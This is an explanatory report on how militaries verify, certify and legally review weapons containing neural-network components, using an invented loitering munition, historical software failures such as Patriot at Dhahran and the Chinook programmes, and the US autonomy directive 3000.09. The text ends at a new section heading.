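# How militaries test, certify and legally review weapons that contain opaque machine-learning components

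## What a learned component is and why ordinary software checks do not reach it

A new weapon has to pass several approvals before soldiers may use it. Engineers rate how much harm its software could do, test crews try it on ranges, airworthiness authorities certify it if it flies, and lawyers check that soldiers could use it lawfully. Most of the rules behind these approvals date from when programmers wrote all the software, and they assume that a document states what the software must do. Some weapons now contain a learned component, which is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a programmer's instructions. For a learned component, that document is missing or incomplete.

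The learned components are mostly neural networks. A network passes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, through a series of layers. Each layer turns its input x into σ(Wx + b), where W is a table of numbers called weights, b is a list of numbers called biases, and σ is a simple fixed function. The last layer gives a score to each possible label. A training program, not a person, sets the weights. In supervised learning, the usual method, the program runs the network on examples that people have already labelled and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the outputs move closer to those labels. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean, describes the aim as approximating a function that engineers cannot easily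 implement directly.

The finished network is opaque in that an inspector can print out every weight, but the printout does not show why a particular image gets a particular label.

### An invented munition

The rest of this report uses one invented example, a loitering munition. A loitering munition is a small uncrewed aircraft with a warhead that can circle over an area before diving on a target. This one carries a camera and a neural network that labels each vehicle in the picture as, for example, a truck, a bus or a particular model of tank.

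In mode A, the operator watches the video and picks one vehicle, and the munition homes on it, relying on the network to keep recognising that vehicle from frame to frame. In mode B, the operator marks out an area on a map, and the munition searches it for any tank of a given model and attacks when the network labels something as a match. The network can be identical in both modes, but a wrong label is more dangerous in mode B because no person has looked at the target. If the network labels a bus as the tank, the munition may dive on the bus.

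The munition also contains plenty of hand-written code. One of its requirements might be that the warhead shall arm only if the munition has flown at least 300 metres and the operator has sent the arming command.

### How engineers check hand-written code

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its stated requirements, from validation, which checks that a system meeting those requirements does what its users need in real conditions. If a warhead is required to arm at exactly 300 metres, verification checks that the code arms it at that distance. Validation checks whether 300 metres is too close to friendly troops.

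The best-documented version of the method comes from civil aviation, where the governing standard is DO-178C. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains the checks as they stood in DO-178C's predecessor, DO-178B. The checks start from written requirements, each of which must be testable. Developers must link every requirement to code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement, a practice called traceability. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) points out that code with no requirement behind it counts against the applicant even if it works correctly. Reviewers also read the code to check that it meets the requirements.

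Engineers then write tests from the requirements, not from the code. Structural coverage measures how much of the code those tests exercised. Statement coverage, the weakest measure, requires only that every line has run at least once. For the arming rule, one test is enough, in which the munition has flown 400 metres, the operator has sent the command and the warhead arms. If the programmer typed "or" where the requirement has "and", that test still passes, but the munition will arm on the launcher as soon as the operator sends the command. Decision coverage requires one test in which the warhead arms and one in which it does not. Those two tests will also miss the mistake if both conditions are false in the second.

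Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, closes this gap. It requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself, so the tests must include distance without command and command without distance. DO-178B demands MC/DC only for level A software, the most dangerous class. NASA also requires it for its own safety-critical software. Its appeal is that a decision with n conditions can need as few as n + 1 tests, while trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues found real airborne code with 36 or more conditions in one expression. With 36 conditions, MC/DC needs at least 37 tests, while trying every combination could take about 69 billion, or nearly 22 years of testing at a hundred tests a second.

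Measuring coverage also helps testers find unintended functions. Tests written from requirements can show that intended functions work, but they are poor at revealing unintended ones. If some code has not run after all the requirements-based tests, either a test is missing or the code does something nobody asked for.

None of this proves a program correct. Hayhurst and colleagues say that no one had managed to define an objective test measure of software quality, and that it is risky to draw conclusions from anything short of testing every input. The method still works as well as it does because hand-written code tends to handle large blocks of inputs the same way. The arming code, for example, does the same thing at 400 metres as at 4,000, and anyone who reads the line can see this.

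### The same checks on a neural network

An engineer can write a requirement for the vehicle recogniser, for instance that it must correctly label 95% of the target tanks within a certain range in daylight. That sets a score to reach, but it does not specify which arrangements of pixels are tanks, which a programmer would need to know to write the code. The training images supply examples of this instead. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report meant to inform the US aviation regulator, treats the data as instances of the requirements on the model's behaviour. This is reasonable, but a set of examples is an odd specification, since it does not give the correct label for any image outside the set.

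Traceability is the next check to fail. No single weight in the network can be linked to a requirement it implements, because each weight plays some part in the scores for trucks, buses and tanks alike. If the rule against code without a requirement applied to weights, it would reject all of them or none. Agogino and colleagues say that engineers cannot readily establish this link for perception tasks, though they can for simpler inputs such as airspeed and altitude. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) identifies the same gap in certification.

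Code review does not help much either. A reviewer can confirm that the program running the network multiplies and adds correctly, but the same program would run just as correctly with weights that made the network label every bus a tank.

Full code coverage does not show how a neural network will handle a new image. *DeepXplore* (2017) reports that ten randomly picked inputs per network were enough to execute 100% of the lines of code in every network tested. This is expected, because a typical network puts every image through the same arithmetic and has hardly any branches for a test to miss.

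Researchers have tried to adapt the idea to neural networks by counting neurons, the individual units within a layer, instead of lines of code. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output passes some threshold on at least one test. In the *DeepXplore* experiment it never rose above 34%, which made it look more demanding than line coverage. But *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100%, and notes that unusual behaviour still turned up beyond that point. The result depends on the threshold the tester picks, which may explain the difference. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 papers on such measures. Several studies it describes found no reliable link between neuron coverage and a network's mistakes on natural inputs. Surprise coverage, which compares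 the network's internal activity on a test input with its activity on the training data, did better in some of them.

More refined measures have their own problems. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examines a leading one, which uses the variance, or spread, of each neuron's outputs. Two tests that drive a neuron to +10 and −10 give a variance of 100. Adding two more, at +5 and −5, lowers the variance to 62.5, so measured coverage falls even though the tester has done more testing. The measure also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop.

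*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) objects that high neuron coverage means only that the tests exercised many of the features the network learned in training. A better formula for coverage would not fix this. If neither the training images nor the test images show tanks under snow, coverage can be excellent and the munition can still fail in snow.

The remaining option is to test many inputs and reason about the ones in between, which is difficult because a small change to an image can change its label. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* describes "chaotic changes in response to small input variations" and says that machine learning lacks a theory that would let testers interpolate between test points. (The department, or Pentagon, has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.)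 "Chaotic" is probably too strong for a competent recogniser, which will give most images the same label if a few pixels change. Hand-written code also has sudden jumps, such as the arming rule's switch at 300 metres. A tester can find that jump in the code and test on both sides of it, but nobody knows in advance where the network's jumps are.

### Three problems that go by the name "black box"

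People who call a neural network a black box are usually combining three problems: the task has no complete specification, nobody can understand the component by reading it, and the environment changes after testing. These problems are worth separating because hand-written software has some of them too, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

The lack of a specification comes more from the task than from the use of neural networks. If a programmer wrote a tank recogniser by hand, with rules about turrets and track widths, there would still be no complete definition of a tank in pixels to check it against. Ordinary avionics software has a milder form of this problem. Hayhurst and colleagues give incomplete requirements as one reason a test set that covers every requirement may still be a poor test.

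Some networks for aircraft collision avoidance do have a complete specification. For the ACAS X family of systems, engineers compute the right advice for each situation in advance and store it in a table. Even a heavily reduced version of the table takes more than 2 gigabytes, and a recent flight computer has only 512 megabytes of memory, so researchers train a network to reproduce it. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) checked networks for simplified versions of the system against every table entry. The best designs got at least 97% right. A small lookup table stores the correct answers for the rest and overrides the network on those inputs. The combination then matches the specification at every entry, but the check does not cover input values that fall between entries.

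Nobody had to understand the network to get that result, because the specification made up for its being as opaque as any other. The munition's designers have no such table, and even understanding their network completely would not give them one. They would know what the network responds to, but would still have to judge whether it should respond to those things.

Opacity, unlike the missing specification, comes mainly from learning. Large old programs can be very hard to understand, but an engineer can usually take one line and work out what it is for. Opacity is also different from randomness, though people sometimes confuse the two. A vehicle recogniser with frozen weights should give the same answer to the same image every time, yet all the checks above fail on it. Zietsman attributes much of the breakdown of aviation's rules to AI systems being non-deterministic, which fits chatbots,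 because they choose their words partly by chance, but does not fit the recogniser.

A change in the environment, such as the weather or the time of day, can cause distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it meets in use. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), written for the US Department of the Air Force, calls it a certainty that fielded models will meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in unexpected ways. In war, the enemy also tries to cause distribution shift, using netting, decoys and metal cages welded onto tanks. Changed conditions can defeat hand-written software too, as when the arming code gets its distance from satellite navigation and the signal is jammed. But an engineer can find that dependence in the design and consider whether it will hold, whereas the network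 acquired its dependences from the training images and there is no list of them to check.

### What an approver can look at instead

An approver needs assurance, meaning justified confidence that the system has a stated property, together with the evidence for it. For the munition, the approver can draw on six broad kinds of evidence.

- The development process: records of where the images came from, who labelled them, and whether the developers kept the test images out of training. Cima and colleagues describe a "W-shaped" process that adds checks on data and learning to the usual sequence of design and test stages. A careful process can still produce a bad network.
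- Test results, from stored images and from flights on a range. No finite set of tests can certify every possible image, and statistics limit what an affordable number of flights can show.
- Mathematical analysis, for example a proof that no small change in brightness will alter the label of a given image. Christensen and colleagues note that for one well-known proof tool the computing cost grows exponentially with the size of the network.
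- Inspection of the network's internals, which yields interpretability evidence: findings about how the model produces its outputs. One method in the NASA report extracts rules of the form "if these neurons show this pattern, the output is this label". How far to trust such findings is an unsettled question.
- Service history, the record of how the component has behaved in use. Retraining undermines it, since the old record belongs to the old weights.
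- Design limits around the component. A hand-written routine could forbid any attack outside the area the operator marked, and the ordinary checks work on that routine. A run-time monitor is a part of this sort: simple enough to check, it watches the complex component in operation and takes over when a limit is reached. The limit on area keeps a mislabelled bus outside it safe and does nothing for a bus inside.

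Civil aviation has been working on how to combine these for some years. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021) aimed to list how and why existing standards cannot be relied on for AI. Since then, according to Christensen and colleagues, researchers have fitted some learned components, including one that reads runway signs, into conventional assurance processes up to level C, the middle of aviation's five levels. Above that level the standard methods are not enough, and a review they cite found no single method sufficient for all levels. Agogino and colleagues examine much of the same evidence in detail but do not settle how much of it a component of a given criticality should need.

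## Military software failures and what verification missed

Military software failed in serious ways long before any of it used machine learning. Official inquiries into several of these failures established what the checks had missed. In some cases the code worked as its designers intended, and the problem was how people were using it.

### Patriot at Dhahran, 1991

The Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that tracks targets by radar and fires interceptor missiles at them. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, describes the system's worst failure. The designers had expected it to be used in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound, by crews who would run it for only a few hours before moving. In the 1991 Gulf War, the Army used it against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles,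 which fly at about five times the speed of sound, and left it running at fixed sites.

Once the radar has detected a possible Scud, the Patriot's computer predicts where the missile will be next and processes only the radar returns from that area, called the range gate. The prediction depends on the target's velocity and on the time, and the time was slightly wrong. The computer counted tenths of a second as a whole number, so to get seconds it had to multiply by 0.1. Binary has no exact form for 0.1, just as decimals have none for one third. The digits run 0.000110011 and so on for ever, and the Patriot's registers had room for only 24 bits. The stored value was too small by about 0.0000000954. In 100 hours there are 3.6 million tenths of a second, so the clock fell behind by

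3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

The auditors calculated how far this moved the range gate away from a Scud:

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The Patriot loses a Scud when the gate has shifted by 50%, which takes about 20 hours. The Army could have calculated this beforehand from Israeli data that the Patriot project office received on 11 February 1991. The data showed a 20% shift after 8 hours, and the shift grows in proportion to running time. Officials did not do the calculation because they assumed that nobody else ran the system for so long. They released corrected software on 16 February, and five days later they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was.

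On 25 February a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for over 100 hours when a Scud arrived. The battery did not engage it, and the missile hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The corrected software reached Dhahran the next day. Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock.

Structural coverage would probably not have exposed this fault. Testers could have run every line and every decision within minutes of switching the system on, when the error was still too small to notice. A test lasting a full day would have revealed it, as would a reviewer who asked how the rounding error grew with time. The only endurance test the auditors mention took place after the war. This was a failure of validation more than of verification, because the software was good enough for the original requirement to run for a few hours, but the Army changed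 how it used the system without checking that the requirement still fitted.

The Israelis found the drift because they attached data recorders to their Patriots. The system had no built-in recorder, and American commanders had decided against portable ones because they feared the recorders would shut the system down.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

Software can also work correctly while the people using it make mistakes. The cruiser USS Vincennes carried Aegis, which combines radar, computers and displays to track many aircraft and ships at once. Aegis did not identify types of aircraft, so the crew had to do it. Investigators later judged the ship's combat systems and training satisfactory, but the US military had little experience of using Aegis in battle.

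On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airfield. Seven minutes later, two missiles from the ship destroyed the airliner, which was carrying 290 people.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes for the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Aegis had tracked the aircraft accurately, and the tapes showed it climbing steadily, but the crew had told their captain that it was an F-14 fighter descending towards them.

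The F-14 label came from identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which a radio signal prompts an aircraft's transponder to reply with a code. The operator briefly saw a code that the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. He had pointed his equipment at the airfield, and it did not automatically follow the departing airliner, so he may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The mistake about altitude is harder to explain. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude, but the smaller consoles showed the aircraft climbing. The medical experts Fogarty consulted suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who already believe they are under attack misread information to fit that belief.

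The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much this mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it. The aircraft was closing on the ship and ignoring warnings, and without the F-14 label it would still have been labelled "unidentified assumed hostile". If Crowe was right, the classification rule was a major cause of the shootdown, because it left the crew only a few minutes to find proof that an unknown aircraft was harmless. Crist ordered a correction to guidance under which forces labelled every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

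Checking the Aegis code against its requirements could not have prevented the shootdown, because the system's data were correct. An exercise that put a tired crew through a gunboat fight with airliners overhead might have shown how easily the crew could misread the displays. Crist wanted battle simulations to measure the effects of stress. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Pentagon would modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests, but would not discipline anyone.

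### Patriot against friendly aircraft, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot did more of the classifying itself. Its main task was to stop ballistic missiles, but it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, called the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

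Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. In a third incident, a Patriot mistakenly tracked an American fighter, and the fighter's crew bombed the Patriot's radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*.

One of the two aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The Patriot's computer classed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an IFF signal and got no answer, had about a minute to decide, and fired, as their rules allowed. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), traced part of the cause to the programmed criteria for recognising such missiles. The criteria were very broad because they had to cover many missiles from around the world, and the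 Tornado met them as it descended to land. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

Several other things also had to go wrong. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit displays may not have shown. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had a poor picture of the airspace. Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and it focused on generic threats instead of false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

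American investigators put more weight on the aircraft. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), published by DVIDS, the US military's media service, US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed procedure. The British board agreed that a working transponder would have prevented the engagement. But transponders do fail, and classification criteria should be safe when they do.

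The Defense Science Board explained why even rare mistakes mattered. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, and the board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1. With some 60 Patriot units deployed, there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft. A system that mistakes a friend for an enemy once in a million observations would make a few such mistakes over that many observations.

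Testers could have looked for the fault in the criteria by running the flight paths of coalition aircraft, including ordinary landings in Kuwait, through the classifier and counting the false alarms. The IFF problem required no new test, because the system's main encrypted mode had already performed badly in many training exercises. The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had resolved to fix it. As at Dhahran, the organisation had evidence of a fault before anyone died. Field data were still poor, however, and the board said there was often too little to establish the exact causes. It recommended giving operators more control over the system's major actions.

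### The Chinook Mk 2 engine software

An approver can also go ahead when a review has stopped before it was finished. The Royal Air Force's Chinook Mk 2 transport helicopter had engines controlled by a computer called the full authority digital engine control, or FADEC. The Ministry of Defence hired the contractor EDS-Scicon to examine its code. Computer Weekly's *Chinook report slams flawed MoD procurement methods* reports that the reviewers gave up in 1993 because they were finding so many anomalies, having recorded 485 in less than 20% of the code. If the rest was similar, the whole program held more than 2,400. An anomaly is not always a bug, since reviewers may count unclear documentation as well as real errors, but the program had not passed its review.

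The air force approved the software for service a few months later. Collins reported in *NAO report puts software at the heart of Chinook debate* that the ministry's own airworthiness assessors, at Boscombe Down, had not approved it.

On 2 June 1994 a Chinook Mk 2 flew into a hillside on the Mull of Kintyre in Scotland, killing all 29 people on board. The government overturned the official finding of pilot error in 2011. Some specialists suspect the software, but clearing the pilots did not establish that the software failed, and the cause remains unknown. The crash is therefore weak evidence about verification, because nobody can say which check would have prevented it. The decision to put the aircraft into service is better evidence, because the Ministry of Defence's assessors had withheld their approval.

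Relatives of the dead have campaigned together since 2024 for a judge-led public inquiry and the release of all the files, according to Morning Star's *MoD 'cannot be allowed to win' over Chinook crash inquiry, say families*. In mid-2026 they were still arguing against claims that it was too late. The Chinook Justice Campaign says they have delivered a petition with 50,000 signatures to Downing Street. They have also complained to the Information Commissioner, the UK's data-protection regulator, about how the ministry handled their private information, according to West Coast Today's *Chinook families take MoD complaints to information watchdog*.

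### The Chinook Mk 3, grounded because nobody could check it

The ministry made the opposite choice with the next version. In 1995 it decided that eight of the Chinooks it was buying should be an enhanced model, the Mk 3, with longer range, night-vision sensors and better navigation. The National Audit Office's *Battlefield Helicopters* (2004) gives an original budget of £259 million and a planned in-service date of November 1998. The new displays would not fit in the existing cockpit, and the fully digital cockpit in the Dutch air force's Chinooks cost too much, so the ministry settled for a mix of old analogue and new digital instruments.

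By December 2001 the contractor had delivered all eight, and they met the contract, but it did not require anyone to analyse the avionics software to British defence standards. The ministry had expected to rely on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its argument was that the instruments resembled the Dutch ones, but no other aircraft had this hybrid, so the Dutch experience did not apply.

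One of the main avionics contractors later offered access to some of the software data. The auditors warned that this might not help, because the old code was "not amenable" to the techniques for confirming that its design was robust. Without that assurance, crews could fly the Mk 3 only above 500 feet, clear of cloud, and where they could see well enough to fly without relying on the displays. These restrictions limited the aircraft to trial flights.

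In 2004 the auditors estimated that bringing the helicopters up to roughly the standard of the existing fleet would take another £127 million and last until mid-2007. The ministry first pursued a technical project called Fix to Field. In March 2007, because it urgently needed helicopters in Afghanistan, it cancelled the project and decided to convert the aircraft to the simpler Mk 2 standard. The National Audit Office's *Ministry of Defence Chinook Mk3 helicopters*, published in 2008, put the total cost at about £422 million, or nearly £53 million per aircraft. The auditors thought that faster progress on Fix to Field would have made the conversion unnecessary. According to FlightGlobal, they also thought the cancelled project would have cost £85 million more but was "well planned, technically mature, and affordable".

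Members of Parliament on the Public Accounts Committee were harsher. Their *Report on MoD's Chinook helicopter programme* (2009) blamed the decision to buy the aircraft without securing access to the source code, the text that programmers write. The committee's chairman, Edward Leigh, called that decision "appalling". The committee also said that, with the aircraft grounded, troops in Afghanistan had fewer helicopters and made more dangerous journeys by road, while special forces flew modified Mk 2s that were harder to control at night. The Mk 3 entered service about eight years after delivery, according to Shephard Media's *Mk3 Chinook joins the ranks, finally*.

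The ministry restricted the Mk 3 because it could not show that the aircraft's software was sound, although nobody had shown that it was faulty. This makes the case the closest precedent for refusing a learned component that nobody can inspect. It is also a warning against leaving verification until after delivery. The ministry could have specified analysis of the software in 1995, when it was still free to choose different avionics, but by 2004 that analysis had become slow, expensive and perhaps impossible.

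Access to information remains a concern for the UK's new Chinooks. In an answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Chinook Helicopters* (2025), a minister linked a risk to the programme's certification to the timely sharing of information.

### Drone boats in testing, 2025

Autonomous systems are now failing in tests, though the public knows much less about these failures. In August 2025 Reuters reported two accidents involving uncrewed boats for the US Navy. In a test off California, one boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, another boat struck it, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Some weeks earlier, an uncrewed boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing that boat's captain into the sea.

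Reuters's unnamed sources blamed software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. Their account does not come from a published inquiry, and it does not establish whether a learned component played any part. If it is right, much of the remedy is conventional engineering. Engineers can specify what a boat should do when it loses contact with its autonomy software or receives a command to accelerate while under tow, and test both cases in harbour. Test programmes exist to find such faults, but the crews of nearby boats need protection during the tests.

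### What carries over to learned components

The Dhahran failure applies most directly to machine learning, because armies will keep using equipment in conditions its designers did not plan for. With a learned component, they would have less warning of failure. The Patriot's error grew linearly with running time, so one measurement at 8 hours was enough to predict failure at 20. The operators of the loitering munition have no comparable way to predict how accuracy will fall as snow gets deeper. It might decline gradually or collapse at the first few centimetres, so testers would have to measure it at several depths.

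Software with a learned component also has to be repaired differently. The Patriot's programmers found the calculation that was losing time and compensated for the error, and the auditors could check the correction by redoing the arithmetic. If the munition's network mistakes buses for tanks, its developers can add pictures of buses and retrain it, but they cannot locate the fault within the network. They have to test it again to find out whether the fault is gone and whether retraining has introduced another.

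Investigators would also lose the human-written criteria that the Tornado inquiry depended on. The board could compare the criteria that classed the aircraft as a missile with the aircraft's flight profile and say they were too broad. If a trained network had done the same job, the board could have replayed the flight and seen the wrong label, but it would have needed interpretability evidence to learn why the network gave that label. However, a classifier trained on recordings of real aircraft might have been less likely than the 2003 criteria to confuse a landing Tornado with a missile. Opaque components can be more accurate than the readable rules they replace, which is one reason militaries want them.

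When targets are rare, false matches can outnumber real ones, whatever kind of software does the classifying. Suppose the munition, in mode B, searches an area with one enemy tank and 400 other vehicles. If its network mistakes 1% of the other vehicles for the tank, it will produce about four false matches and at most one real one. The same network would look excellent on a test set with equal numbers of tanks and other vehicles.

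Recording is harder for the munition than for a Patriot battery, because a successful attack destroys the munition and the data stored on it. The munition would have to transmit its pictures and the network's scores before impact, and an enemy jamming its radio will stop some of them from arriving.

The ministry should have asked for source code in the Chinook Mk 3 contract, and a buyer of the munition should likewise ask for the weights, training images and labels. Having them would solve the problem of access, but not the other problem the auditors raised, which is that code can be hard to analyse even when the analyst has it. Old avionics code was hard to analyse partly because of how people had written it, and another supplier might have written it better, whereas neural networks are normally hard to analyse.

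These cases justify only limited confidence in inspection. Inquiries study failures, so they show little about how many faults ordinary checks catch. Few of these failures were caused by something hidden in the software. A careful reading of the code could have found the Patriot's clock error. The data on the Vincennes were correct, and the Patriot's broad criteria could be read before the 2003 war.

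## Which approvals a system needs before it is built and fielded

In the United States, a weapon that can choose its own targets may need approval from some of the Pentagon's most senior officials, whatever kind of software it uses to choose them. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires this approval, known as senior review, for certain autonomous weapons. Three officials must approve the weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. Weapons that do not need senior review still go through the Pentagon's ordinary buying process, which has its own tests and legal review.

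### What the directive allows

The Department of Defense directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator, and sets out how to get such a weapon approved. It does not ban these weapons or require a human "in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack, though people often think it does.

The general standard for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is that the design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require manual control. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites an example from Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, in which a person assesses the surroundings and decides to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself.

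So all the human judgment can come before launch. For the loitering munition in mode B, an officer might study recent photographs of the area, conclude that the only large vehicles there are enemy tanks, and limit the search to 20 minutes. These steps could meet the standard even though nobody sees the target before the munition dives on it.

No official definition specifies how much judgment is appropriate. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a mid-2026 analysis, attributes much of the confusion about the policy to this phrase. In a 2016 statement at the United Nations, American diplomats said the term is deliberately flexible because the right amount of judgment changes with the environment in which the weapon operates. That is a good reason not to write one rule for every weapon, but a weaker reason not to publish worked examples. Without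 examples, the officials reviewing mode B have to decide for themselves whether marking an area on a map is enough.

The directive sets out how to apply for approval of an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but it does not show whether any application has succeeded. It therefore does not support the reading, which Just Security considers natural, that the US military currently authorises no such weapon. There are no reports of the US military deploying one, but the Pentagon has not directly denied doing so.

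### Which weapons need senior review

The directive covers armed systems with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, or unarmed vehicles and aircraft.

The last of these exclusions leaves a large gap. Suppose the munition's network ran instead on an unarmed reconnaissance drone that sent the positions of supposed tanks to an artillery battery. The directive would not apply to the drone, even though the battery could fire on a bus that the network had mislabelled as a tank.

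Among the weapons that the directive does cover, the Department of Defense exempts four kinds from senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, provided they have no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend a base with people in it, or a crewed ship or vehicle, against attacks that are urgent or too numerous to handle one by one. They may select only materiel targets, meaning equipment and not people.
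- Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles, again only against materiel.
- Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, for instance by disabling an engine without striking it.

"Operator-supervised" means that a person can step in and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

A Patriot battery firing automatically at incoming ballistic missiles would probably fit the second exemption. The exemption likely exists because militaries have relied on such defences for decades and aim them at missiles. But defensive weapons can hit the wrong target, as a Patriot did when it destroyed the British Tornado in 2003. Exempt weapons must still pass the directive's tests, which apply to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon.

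### Modes A and B under the directive

Mode A is semi-autonomous because the operator picks the vehicle. The Department of Defense classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. The definition expressly allows the weapon to track the target, guide itself to it and choose when to fire, as long as the operator keeps control over which targets to attack.

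In mode B the operator has chosen an area and a model of tank. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks is an example of a specific target group, but a general class of targets or a particular model of tank is not, so mode B is autonomous. It also needs senior review, because it attacks vehicles anywhere in the area rather than defending a base or a ship, and none of the exemptions covers that.

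The same network thus gets different levels of scrutiny in the two modes only if they belong to separate products. A weapon with both modes needs senior review as a whole. The manufacturer could avoid this by selling a version with only mode A. If it later offered mode B as a software update, the update would make the weapon autonomous, and the army would need approval before development and again before fielding. Commanders in the field may not make such a change without specific approval.

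The network's mistakes can also affect mode A, although it is reasonable to look harder at mode B because in mode A a person has at least seen the target. Suppose the operator picks a tank, smoke hides it for two seconds, and when the smoke clears there is a bus near where the tank was. If the network misidentifies the bus as the tank, the munition will hit the bus. The weapon remains semi-autonomous under the directive, because the definition depends on what the weapon is intended to engage.

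An autonomous weapon is one that "can" select and engage targets without an operator, while a semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended" to engage only targets an operator has selected. Because the first definition depends on capability and the second on intent, many modern weapons could meet both. Just Security describes the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril, which can recognise and track targets by themselves. Anduril has marketed them with the operator in a supervising role, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on whether to attack. A weapon like this can skip senior review if its makers and users intend the operator always to make that decision. An engineer looking only at the software might not be able to tell which class the weapon belongs to.

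Autonomous weapons that search for a class of target are not new. From the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radar transmitters, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Engineers can describe a radar's signal in advance much more easily than they can describe a tank in pixels. The V2U, a Russian loitering munition, is closer to Mode B. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous after Russia deployed it in February 2025, and it can reportedly use AI to find, select and attack targets without an operator.

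The boundary is hard to apply when targets move. In an example from Just Security, reconnaissance aircraft spot a formation of enemy tanks and, 20 minutes later, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack it. The formation looks like a specific target group, but by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, or who would be responsible if doing so broke the law.

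A learned component makes this harder. The munition's network can recognise a model of tank, but an image doesn't show whether the tank belonged to the formation that the commander saw. Tanks of the same model from another unit in the area will get the same label. The designers could only approximate "that formation" with limits on place and time, and the approximation gets worse as the flight gets longer. A weapon approved as semi-autonomous could then behave much like mode B.

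The military service buying a weapon usually makes the first judgment about its class. The Department of Defense expects officials to document any decision that a weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding. A working group of Pentagon officials can advise on whether a weapon needs senior review, but only when a service or agency asks. A service that wants to field a munition quickly has an incentive to describe it as mode A.

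### Who signs and what they must verify

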